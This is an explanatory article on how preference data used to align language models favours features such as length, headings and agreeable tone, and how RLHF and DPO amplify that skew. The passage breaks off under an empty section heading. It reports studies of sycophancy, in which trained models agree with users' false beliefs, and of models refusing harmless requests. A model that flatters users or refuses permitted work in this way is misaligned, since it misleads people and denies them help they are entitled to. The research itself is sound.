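# Preference feature bias in the data used to align language models

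## Preference data, preference features and the distribution they are meant to follow

Preference feature bias is an imbalance in the data used to train language models to behave as assistants. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can continue almost any passage, including rude, false and useless ones. In a later step, called alignment, a judge reads a prompt and two possible answers and marks the better one, and developers train the model further to produce answers of the marked kind. The judges' choices tend to favour certain properties of an answer, such as length, headings or an agreeable tone, more than the developers intended. Training can amplify this bias until the finished model writes overly long answers, flatters its users or refuses harmless requests.

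Whether a dataset has this bias depends on which features it should have favoured. Published studies use different criteria for this, which probably explains some of the apparent disagreement between them.

### One label, several reasons

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a judge has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, the prompt might ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. One answer says in a single casual sentence that it is usually fine. The other is three formal paragraphs long, lists the doses under a heading and advises people with kidney disease to ask a pharmacist first. The judge chooses the longer answer.

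A preference pair records which of two responses a judge chose, but not the reason. A judge who chose the longer response may have found it clearer or safer, may like formal prose, or may take length as a sign of effort, and the label would be the same in each case. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, call a property that may sway the choice a preference feature. They sort these features into five domains with five options each; conciseness, for instance, is a sub-feature of style.

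The missing reason for each choice matters in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. A model trained to predict the choices in one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would score near chance, so this model must have learned properties that win under one question and lose under the other. The interface also let judges indicate how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

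### From labels to scores

A label ranks two answers, while training needs a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the scores fix the probability of one answer beating another. If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

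Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change them.

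A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss falls as the chosen answer pulls ahead. No term in it refers to a reason. If longer answers win 60% of otherwise even comparisons, the network lowers its loss by adding about 0.4 to the score of the longer answer, whether or not the judges cared about length.

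Bai and colleagues give an example in which such a score was badly wrong. The prompt asks for help understanding how the US presidential election works. The first answer is an apology for not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The second refers to a government website and explains the Electoral College at some length, but gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the majority needed out of 538. The test set labels the first, honest answer as better, but the reward models strongly preferred the second. The researchers add that people had written both answers, whereas the reward models had trained only on machine-written text, so this example may overstate how often the error occurs in ordinary use.

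### RLHF, KL divergence and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. Developers start by training the language model on examples of good answers. The resulting model then writes pairs of answers, people label them, and a reward model learns from the labels. In the last phase the language model, which in this role has the name policy and the symbol $\pi_\theta$, writes new answers, and an algorithm adjusts it so as to maximise

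$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The subtracted term penalises distance from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy before this phase. Without it, the policy would start producing answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers. A small $\beta$ allows the policy to move far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

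The distance in question is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model's answers are half concise and half detailed before training, and 20% concise and 80% detailed afterwards. With the old split as $P$ and the new one as $Q$, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.8)\approx 0.22$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.19, so anyone reporting a value needs to state the direction. In RLHF the formula compares probabilities of whole answers. Kim and colleagues use it to compare the shares of the five sub-features within a domain, with the initial model as $P$. This measure is much coarser, so two models can write quite different texts and still have a divergence of zero.

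Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can afford to compute it. Solving for the score gives

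$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap, the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the policy and the pairs alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

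Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty is still present implicitly, through the reference model in the loss. Both methods fit one score per answer to labels that don't include reasons, which is the important similarity for feature bias.

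### Where the labels come from

Crowdworkers in the United States labelled HH-RLHF, the dataset of Bai and colleagues. They chatted with a model and saw two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so the dataset marks the other one as chosen. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At an early stage, about twenty workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers also labelled a sample themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

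*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses AI feedback, meaning preference labels from a language model instead of a person. For each instruction, it takes answers from four models in a pool of 17 and has OpenAI's GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Comparing the scores yields the preference pairs. The pool includes weaker and stronger models of the same family so that a family's writing style does not become a stand-in for quality. This is a sensible precaution in choosing the answers, but it does not correct for any bias GPT-4 has toward a particular style when scoring them.

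Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by popular vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced it to researchers in *Chatbot Arena*, when it had collected over 240,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the count at over 3 million a year later. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for either one, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The names appear only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it, but voters can see the length and formatting of each answer.

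In PRISM, the people who wrote the prompts also judged the answers, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the participant. Participants first described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave, then rated up to four answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" with the numbers hidden (*PRISM-X*, 2026). MultiPref lets researchers compare different kinds of judges. Each of its roughly 10,000 items has two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4-Turbo, according to *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025).

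| Dataset | Size | Purpose | Who labelled it | AI feedback | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 comparisons: 118,000 on helpfulness, 44,000 on harmlessness | Training a helpful and harmless assistant | US crowdworkers | No | Bai and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 instructions, 255,864 answers, 340,025 pairs | Large-scale feedback for open models | GPT-4 | Yes | Cui and colleagues |
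| Chatbot Arena | Over 3 million votes by April 2025; studies use released subsets | Ranking models | Visitors to the website | No | *The Leaderboard Illusion* |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs with five labels each | Comparing human and AI judges | Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo | In part | Findeis and colleagues |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants in 75 countries, about 8,000 conversations | Studying how people differ, above all on contested topics | The participants | No | *PRISM-X*, Findeis and colleagues |

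HelpSteer and the Skywork preference data also appear in this literature. HelpSteer is a family of Nvidia datasets with human ratings of separate qualities of an answer, while the Skywork collection consists largely of data from existing datasets. Both have several releases of different sizes.

### Three distributions

Saying that a dataset "favours structured answers" could mean that many of its answers have headings and lists, or that such answers tend to be preferred over others. Readers may also take it as a prediction that the trained model will write such answers. Each meaning has its own feature distribution, which is the share of cases classified under each sub-feature.

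Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the features on which the offered answers differ from the features that predict the label. If both answers in every pair take a secular view of a question, the votes cannot show whether people prefer secular to traditional answers. How developers generate the answers therefore determines which preferences a dataset can record. Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differ more in content.

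A feature's frequency does not show how strongly it affects the labels. On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues find formatting with headings, lists and bold type in 45% of cases, where it is associated with a 19-point increase in predicted win rate after adjusting for length. Refusals occur in only 16% of cases but are associated with a 31-point decrease. These are correlations, so voters may be reacting to something else that tends to appear alongside headings, but a reward model can still learn to favor the headings themselves.

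Neither distribution fully determines what the trained model will write, which also depends on the training method, the number of rounds and the prompts. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to identify the features in both the preference pairs and the trained models' answers, but they asked it a different question in each case. For a preference pair, they asked which feature had probably led the judge to the chosen answer. For a trained model, they showed GPT-4o one answer at a time and asked which feature that answer was probably based on. The different questions alone could produce a difference between the two sets of percentages. Kim and colleagues' measurements of drift avoid this problem because they compare one model's answers with another's.

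### Four candidates for the intended distribution

Skew is a departure from the distribution the model is supposed to follow, so identifying it requires specifying that distribution. The simplest choice is the original labels, which require no further data collection. Kim and colleagues use them when they assign features to new prompts in the proportions found in their starting data. To measure drift, they instead use the initial model's answers as the reference, so any skew already in that model counts as zero. Comparing a trained model with the original labels can show whether training enlarges a difference, but not whether the labels themselves are faulty. Kim and colleagues describe their starting data as human preferences, but the data come from UltraFeedback, so the preferences their method preserves are largely GPT-4's.

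Researchers can instead collect new human judgements under controlled conditions. They show people a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer rewritten to differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, and compare their choices with those of a reward model. This isolates the feature, but the result depends on which people are asked. The labels in MultiPref give a sense of how much, although the answers being compared differ in many ways at once. Findeis and colleagues measure how closely a set of labels matches a preference for a trait, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the trait "more verbose", two sets of expert labels score 0.30 and 0.32, two sets of non-expert labels score 0.37 each, and GPT-4-Turbo's labels score 0.38. The AI judge therefore favours verbosity too much by the experts' standard but about the right amount by the non-experts'.

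A company with a very broad public may care more about what all its users want. PRISM comes closest to sampling this, with participants from 75 countries and census-representative samples for the United Kingdom and the United States, though all 1,500 were English-speaking crowdworkers. Even a company that knew exactly what its users preferred would have to decide how the model should respond to their differences. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. A model that always followed the majority and wrote lists would disappoint nearly one person in five. Writing paragraphs in a random 18% of answers would match the population's shares, but almost everyone would sometimes get the format they didn't want. To suit both groups, the model has to write paragraphs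 for the people who prefer them. In some cases, a model shouldn't match the population's shares at all. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be aware of but should not assert in half of its answers.

The remaining option is the developer's written specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Its advantage is that developers can use it to identify skew in the judges' own choices. Bai and colleagues had told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful and that they should reward only honest answers, but the workers still often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. This preference is a skew relative to the instruction, though a comparison with the labels would not reveal it. However, specifications seldom contain numbers. A rule that answers should be helpful, for example,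 does not set a target for the share of concise answers.

Refusals on Chatbot Arena show how much the skew found in one dataset can depend on the standard used. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs behind the 31-point penalty and found that the refusing answer was often right to decline a toxic request and that the winning answer often contained unsafe material. If the standard is the original votes, a model that hardly ever refuses matches the data and there is no skew, but the skew is severe if the standard is a specification that requires the model to decline toxic requests. A reward model trained on the Arena votes picked the right answer in 8.9% of the safety cases in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, where guessing would give 25%.

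It is less clear whether Arena is skewed when the standard is other people's preferences. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowers the win rate by 14 points, so Arena looks skewed compared with those crowdworkers. But they were told to pick out the more harmful answer, while Arena's visitors vote for the better one, so some of the difference may come from the question rather than the people. Arena's votes are also weak evidence of what the whole user population wants, because the voters chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots and were judging answers to their own requests, not what the model should do for everyone else.

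## Theory: how a single score per answer enlarges a small skew

A judge who slightly prefers answers with headings will still choose many answers without them, but a policy trained on those choices can end up using headings almost every time. In a simplified case, we can calculate how often using only the formulas for the reward model and KL-regularised training.

### From 60% of choices to 98% of answers

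Suppose that answers with headings, like the longer answers in the earlier example, win 60% of the pairs in which the two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model then adds $\Delta r=\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$ to the score of any answer with headings. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and by a factor that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that have headings, and $p^*$ the share after training. The common factor cancels from the odds, which leaves

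$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta r/\beta}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

If half of the reference model's answers have headings and $\beta=1$, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and the share becomes 60%. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}\approx 57.7$, and about 98% of the answers have headings. The judges' preference is the same in both cases. With a small enough $\beta$, even a 51% win rate has a visible effect:

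| Win rate of the feature in otherwise equal pairs | Share of answers at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

The KL penalty does little to prevent this because changing one yes-or-no feature adds little KL divergence. Raising the share of answers with headings from 50% to 98% adds only about 0.61. At $\beta=0.1$, this increases the penalty by 0.06, while the average reward rises by 0.20.

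The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

Repeated training can have the same effect as a small $\beta$. In online preference learning, developers may replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round. At $\beta=1$, each round then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the share of answers with headings rises from 50% to 60%, then 69%, 77% and 84%. Four such rounds equal one round at $\beta=0.25$. If the developers keep the original reference model and the reward stays the same, the optimum stays at 60% however many rounds they run. Kim and colleagues measured drift over rounds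 in real models, where more than one feature can change at a time.

All of these figures assume that the reward model recovers the 0.405 exactly and that training reaches the exact optimum. They also assume that, headings aside, the reference model's answers with headings are as good and as varied in quality as those without. The figures for the four rounds further assume that judges keep preferring headings at the same 60% rate even when most answers already have them.

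### Preference collapse and preference matching

At $\beta=1$, the policy in the example uses headings exactly as often as headings win comparisons, but only because the reference model started at 50%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make this kind of agreement the goal of training. They call a policy preference matching if the probability it gives each answer is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. When 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, a preference-matching policy gives that answer 51% of the time, whereas a policy that maximises reward without any penalty gives it every time.

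Standard RLHF does neither. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ at $\beta=1$, let $q$ be the reference model's relative preference for $y_1$, $s$ the preference implied by the scores, and $t$ the trained policy's preference. The odds then multiply:

$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If 60% of the judges favour $y_1$ and the reference model already gives it 90% of the time, the trained policy gives it 93% of the time. If the reference model gives it only 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 14% of the time. When the reference model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so does the trained policy, regardless of what the minority of judges prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. It can happen even with a perfect reward model. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of the same general type does not prevent it, because the reference model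 stays in the formula.

To see how common such extremes are, the researchers generated random pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models very often assigned nearly all of the relative probability to one answer, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens (words and word pieces), so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. The experiment is weaker evidence about features than about single answers, because there are so many possible long answers that they can be common as a group even if each one is extremely improbable.

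The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that depends only on the policy's own probabilities:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives $\log\pi_i=r_i+\text{constant}$ for each answer $i$. This is the preference-matching policy. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability across answers.

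In practice, OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text when trained with the plain version. Its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens at each step) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The likely cause is that meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and the reward model's scores for them are unreliable. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to answers to which the reference model gives a high enough probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

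Preference matching limits amplification but preserves any skew already in the scores. If the developers' specification gives no reason to favour headings, a policy that reproduces the judges' 60% preference is still skewed. Matching preferences between individual answers also does not guarantee that a feature appears in the right share of answers. Suppose a prompt has 90 possible detailed answers and 10 concise ones, all with equal scores. A preference-matching policy gives each answer 1% of the time, so 90% of its answers are detailed although the judges have no preference. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste and have no single correct answer.

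### One score for judges who want different things

A 60% win rate for headings could mean that every judge slightly prefers them, or that 60% of the judges always want them and 40% never do. The reward model learns a reward difference of 0.405 either way. A policy that uses headings 98% of the time is a minor annoyance in the first case, but in the second it almost always gives 40% of people a format they dislike.

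In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as who the judge is or what instructions they followed. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by a quantity from voting theory called the Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how much the answer matters to them.

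Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it has an average benefit of $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so its score is 1.39 lower than the alternative's. Starting from an even split, a policy trained at $\beta=1$ mentions the grant in 20% of answers, and one trained at $\beta=0.1$ mentions it in about one answer in a million.

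Averaging over people is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except with some unusual distributions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the variation between people is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. That condition fails for the grant, which matters a great deal to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. No method that uses only comparisons can recover the ranking by average benefit in every such case, even with unlimited data. The researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

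The idea was tested on the HH-RLHF dataset, where the hidden context is whether judges were rating helpfulness or harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both. However, the harmlessness model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as chance, while the combined model's was 68.2%.

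Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that judges disagree about the answer or applied different criteria. In one version, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. In a second version, the figures were 63%, 53% and 41%. Both versions indicate that mixing the datasets adds hidden context, but their figures differ too much to be a reliable measure of how much disagreement a dataset contains. In the second version, ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced the share of successful jailbreaks to 13.4%, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%.

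### Typicality bias

Judges may also favour the answers that the reference model was already most likely to write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the loss of variety in aligned models to typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to believe statements that are easy to read. The researchers represent this tendency with an extra term in the reward:

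$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the actual quality of the answer, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Inserting this reward into the formula for the best policy turns the extra term into an additional power of the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

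Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so the exponent determines how much training changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the reference model produces one of two equally good jokes about coffee, choosing the first 60% of the time. With no typicality bias, training leaves the split at 60 to 40. With $\alpha=0.57$, the first joke's share rises to 65% at $\beta=1$ and to 94% at $\beta=0.1$.

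The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer's separate ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more predictable answer received the higher helpfulness rating. It measured predictability with two language models that had no alignment training. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

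Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or coherence, and some of the measured effect may reflect these differences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which generated text was worse when its likelihood was very high or very low, so very unpredictable answers may deserve some of their low ratings.

Another problem is that the researchers measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the per-token average, the exponent for answers of $L$ tokens is $1+\alpha/(\beta L)$. For 200 tokens at $\beta=0.1$, that is about 1.03 instead of 6.7, so the sharpening is much milder. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

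AI feedback could make typicality bias worse if alignment changed how a model judges text as well as how it writes. Each round of training would then produce a judge with a stronger preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that alignment makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely shifts its judgements towards predictable writing. This suggests that such a feedback loop is less of a concern, though a judge may have had the bias from the start.

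### When training increases sycophancy

The worked example assumed that headings do not come with better or worse content. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition that does not need this assumption. By sycophancy they mean agreeing with a false belief that the user's prompt conveys. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user, with the rest correcting the mistake. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the corrections. After training, the share of agreeing answers changes by

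$$p^*-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy on a prompt therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The same formula works for any yes-or-no feature. For the headings at $\beta=1$, $m_1$ is 1.5 times $m_0$, which gives the increase of 10 percentage points.

When $\beta$ is large, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. When $\beta$ is small, the highest-scoring answers matter most, and the direction of the change can reverse. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 3. The corrections have the higher average, and from an even split, agreement falls to 30% at $\beta=1$. But at $\beta=0.1$ it rises to almost 100%, because the few agreeing answers with a score of 3 outweigh all the others. A developer who compares only a reward model's average scores would miss this rise in agreement.

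Shapira and colleagues argue that the effect practically disappears when the reference model is confident in its knowledge, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. That holds only under weak optimisation. With the 0.405 difference from the headings example, a feature in 1% of the reference model's answers appears in 1.5% of answers at $\beta=1$ but in 37% at $\beta=0.1$.

The researchers also trace the reward difference back to the labels, where only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction matter. If the reward model fits the judges' choices exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward when their log-odds of winning, averaged over these pairs, are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose they have a 60% chance of winning against each of nine corrections, but only a 1% chance against a tenth, much better one.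 They then win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average log-odds are $0.9\times0.405-0.1\times4.595\approx-0.09$. Weak optimisation would therefore reduce sycophancy even though the judges chose agreement more often than correction.

Judges might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena and PRISM both collect judgments this way, but the conjecture is untested.

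To test the theory, they added a user's incorrect belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

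A model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than its counterpart before RLHF, even though most prompts favoured correction. This is consistent with the theory, because large increases in sycophancy on a minority of prompts can outweigh small decreases on the rest, but the comparison does not establish that this was the reason.

### Aligned models can also be too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, find that aligned models can show less variety than people or more, depending on the model and the task, so preference training does not always concentrate a model's answers on a few types. They measure the probability that two answers to the same prompt coincide, or their average similarity, and divide the model's value by the human value. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and a ratio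 below 1 means it has too much. If people want headings 60% of the time and a model uses them 98% of the time, the ratio for this feature is about 1.85.

The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models. On three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than those of real respondents. On programming tasks, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied solutions than human programmers. Further training on examples of human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. With too few examples, this training can leave a model too uniform or too varied, because a model that has not yet learned the human distribution may also spread probability over answers people seldom give.

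These results show that alignment does not always leave models with too little variety. They do not contradict the calculations for preference training, because the additional training used human answers and no preference pairs. Skobelev and colleagues say that the effects of preference objectives persist as preference data grows. A model can have plenty of variety overall and still be skewed in one feature, for instance if its programs differ in structure but all have long comments.

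The evidence that preference training reduces variety is mixed. In earlier work that Skobelev and colleagues review, RLHF reduced variety in summaries but had no meaningful effect on variety in instruction following. In some model families, most of the loss occurred before preference training, when the models learned from example answers. Uniform output from a finished model is therefore weak evidence of skewed preference data unless researchers can compare the model before and after preference training.

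### Correlated features, imperfect rewards and early stopping

Real features rarely vary independently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a base model whose confident-sounding answers are more often correct. The reward model learns to score confident-sounding answers higher, and training then reinforces the confident tone itself.

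The labels may not distinguish two such features. Suppose that every answer with headings in the training data is also more detailed, and that these answers win 60% of the time. A reward model can assign the 0.405 to the headings, to the detail or partly to each, and every split fits the data equally well. If it assigns all of it to the headings, a policy trained at $\beta=0.1$ will use headings in 98% of its answers without adding any detail. More data of the same kind would not help. Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result, that a correction can move a bias to a correlated feature without changing the usual test scores.

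Reward models also fit the labels imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that agreeing answers are still certain to have the higher average reward if the judges' bias is large compared with the model's error. This leaves little room for error when the skew is as small as in the worked example. If all win probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of 3.7 percentage points is enough to remove the guarantee for a 60% win rate, though the skew may still grow.

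Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches its optimum, partly to keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but leaves the policy moving toward the same skewed target. The equations describe that target but not how fast each feature approaches it, so when training stops, a policy might use headings in almost every answer while its tone has hardly changed.

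## Audits that classify the reason for each preference

To predict which features training will amplify, developers need to know which ones the labels favour. One way to find out is to show a language model both answers in a preference pair, tell it which one the judge chose, and ask for the likely reason. Counting the reasons over many pairs gives a feature distribution for the dataset. Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

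### The 25 sub-features and their origin in Janus

GPT-4o had to pick each reason from a fixed list of five domains with five sub-features each:

| Domain | Sub-features |
|---|---|
| Style | Clarity, conciseness, format, vividness, consistency |
| Tone | Formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging, familiar |
| Harmlessness | Sensitivity, safety, accuracy, morality, trustworthiness |
| Background knowledge | Basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert |
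| Informativeness | Relevance, practicality, depth, creativity, efficiency |

The levels of background knowledge describe the user. "Novice", for example, means that the chosen answer suits someone with little experience of the subject.

Kim and colleagues adapted the list from Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. That paper introduced Janus, a model trained to adapt its answers to a description of what the user values, given in the system message (the text that the model receives before the user's prompt). To produce varied system messages, Lee and colleagues chose four dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness) and wrote 18 subdimensions and 107 example values by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then generated new values for each of about 66,000 instructions, bringing the totals to 6,027 subdimensions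 and nearly 800,000 values. Each system message combines values from all four dimensions.

Kim and colleagues used the top five subdimensions in Janus as their sub-features for background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For style, they replaced tone with consistency and made tone a separate domain.

Lee and colleagues wanted variety, so it did little harm if two categories overlapped or a possible preference was missing. Gaps and overlaps matter more when an audit uses the same categories to count reasons, because a reason missing from the list ends up in another category, and a reason that fits two categories may go in either.

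### How GPT-4o assigned the reasons

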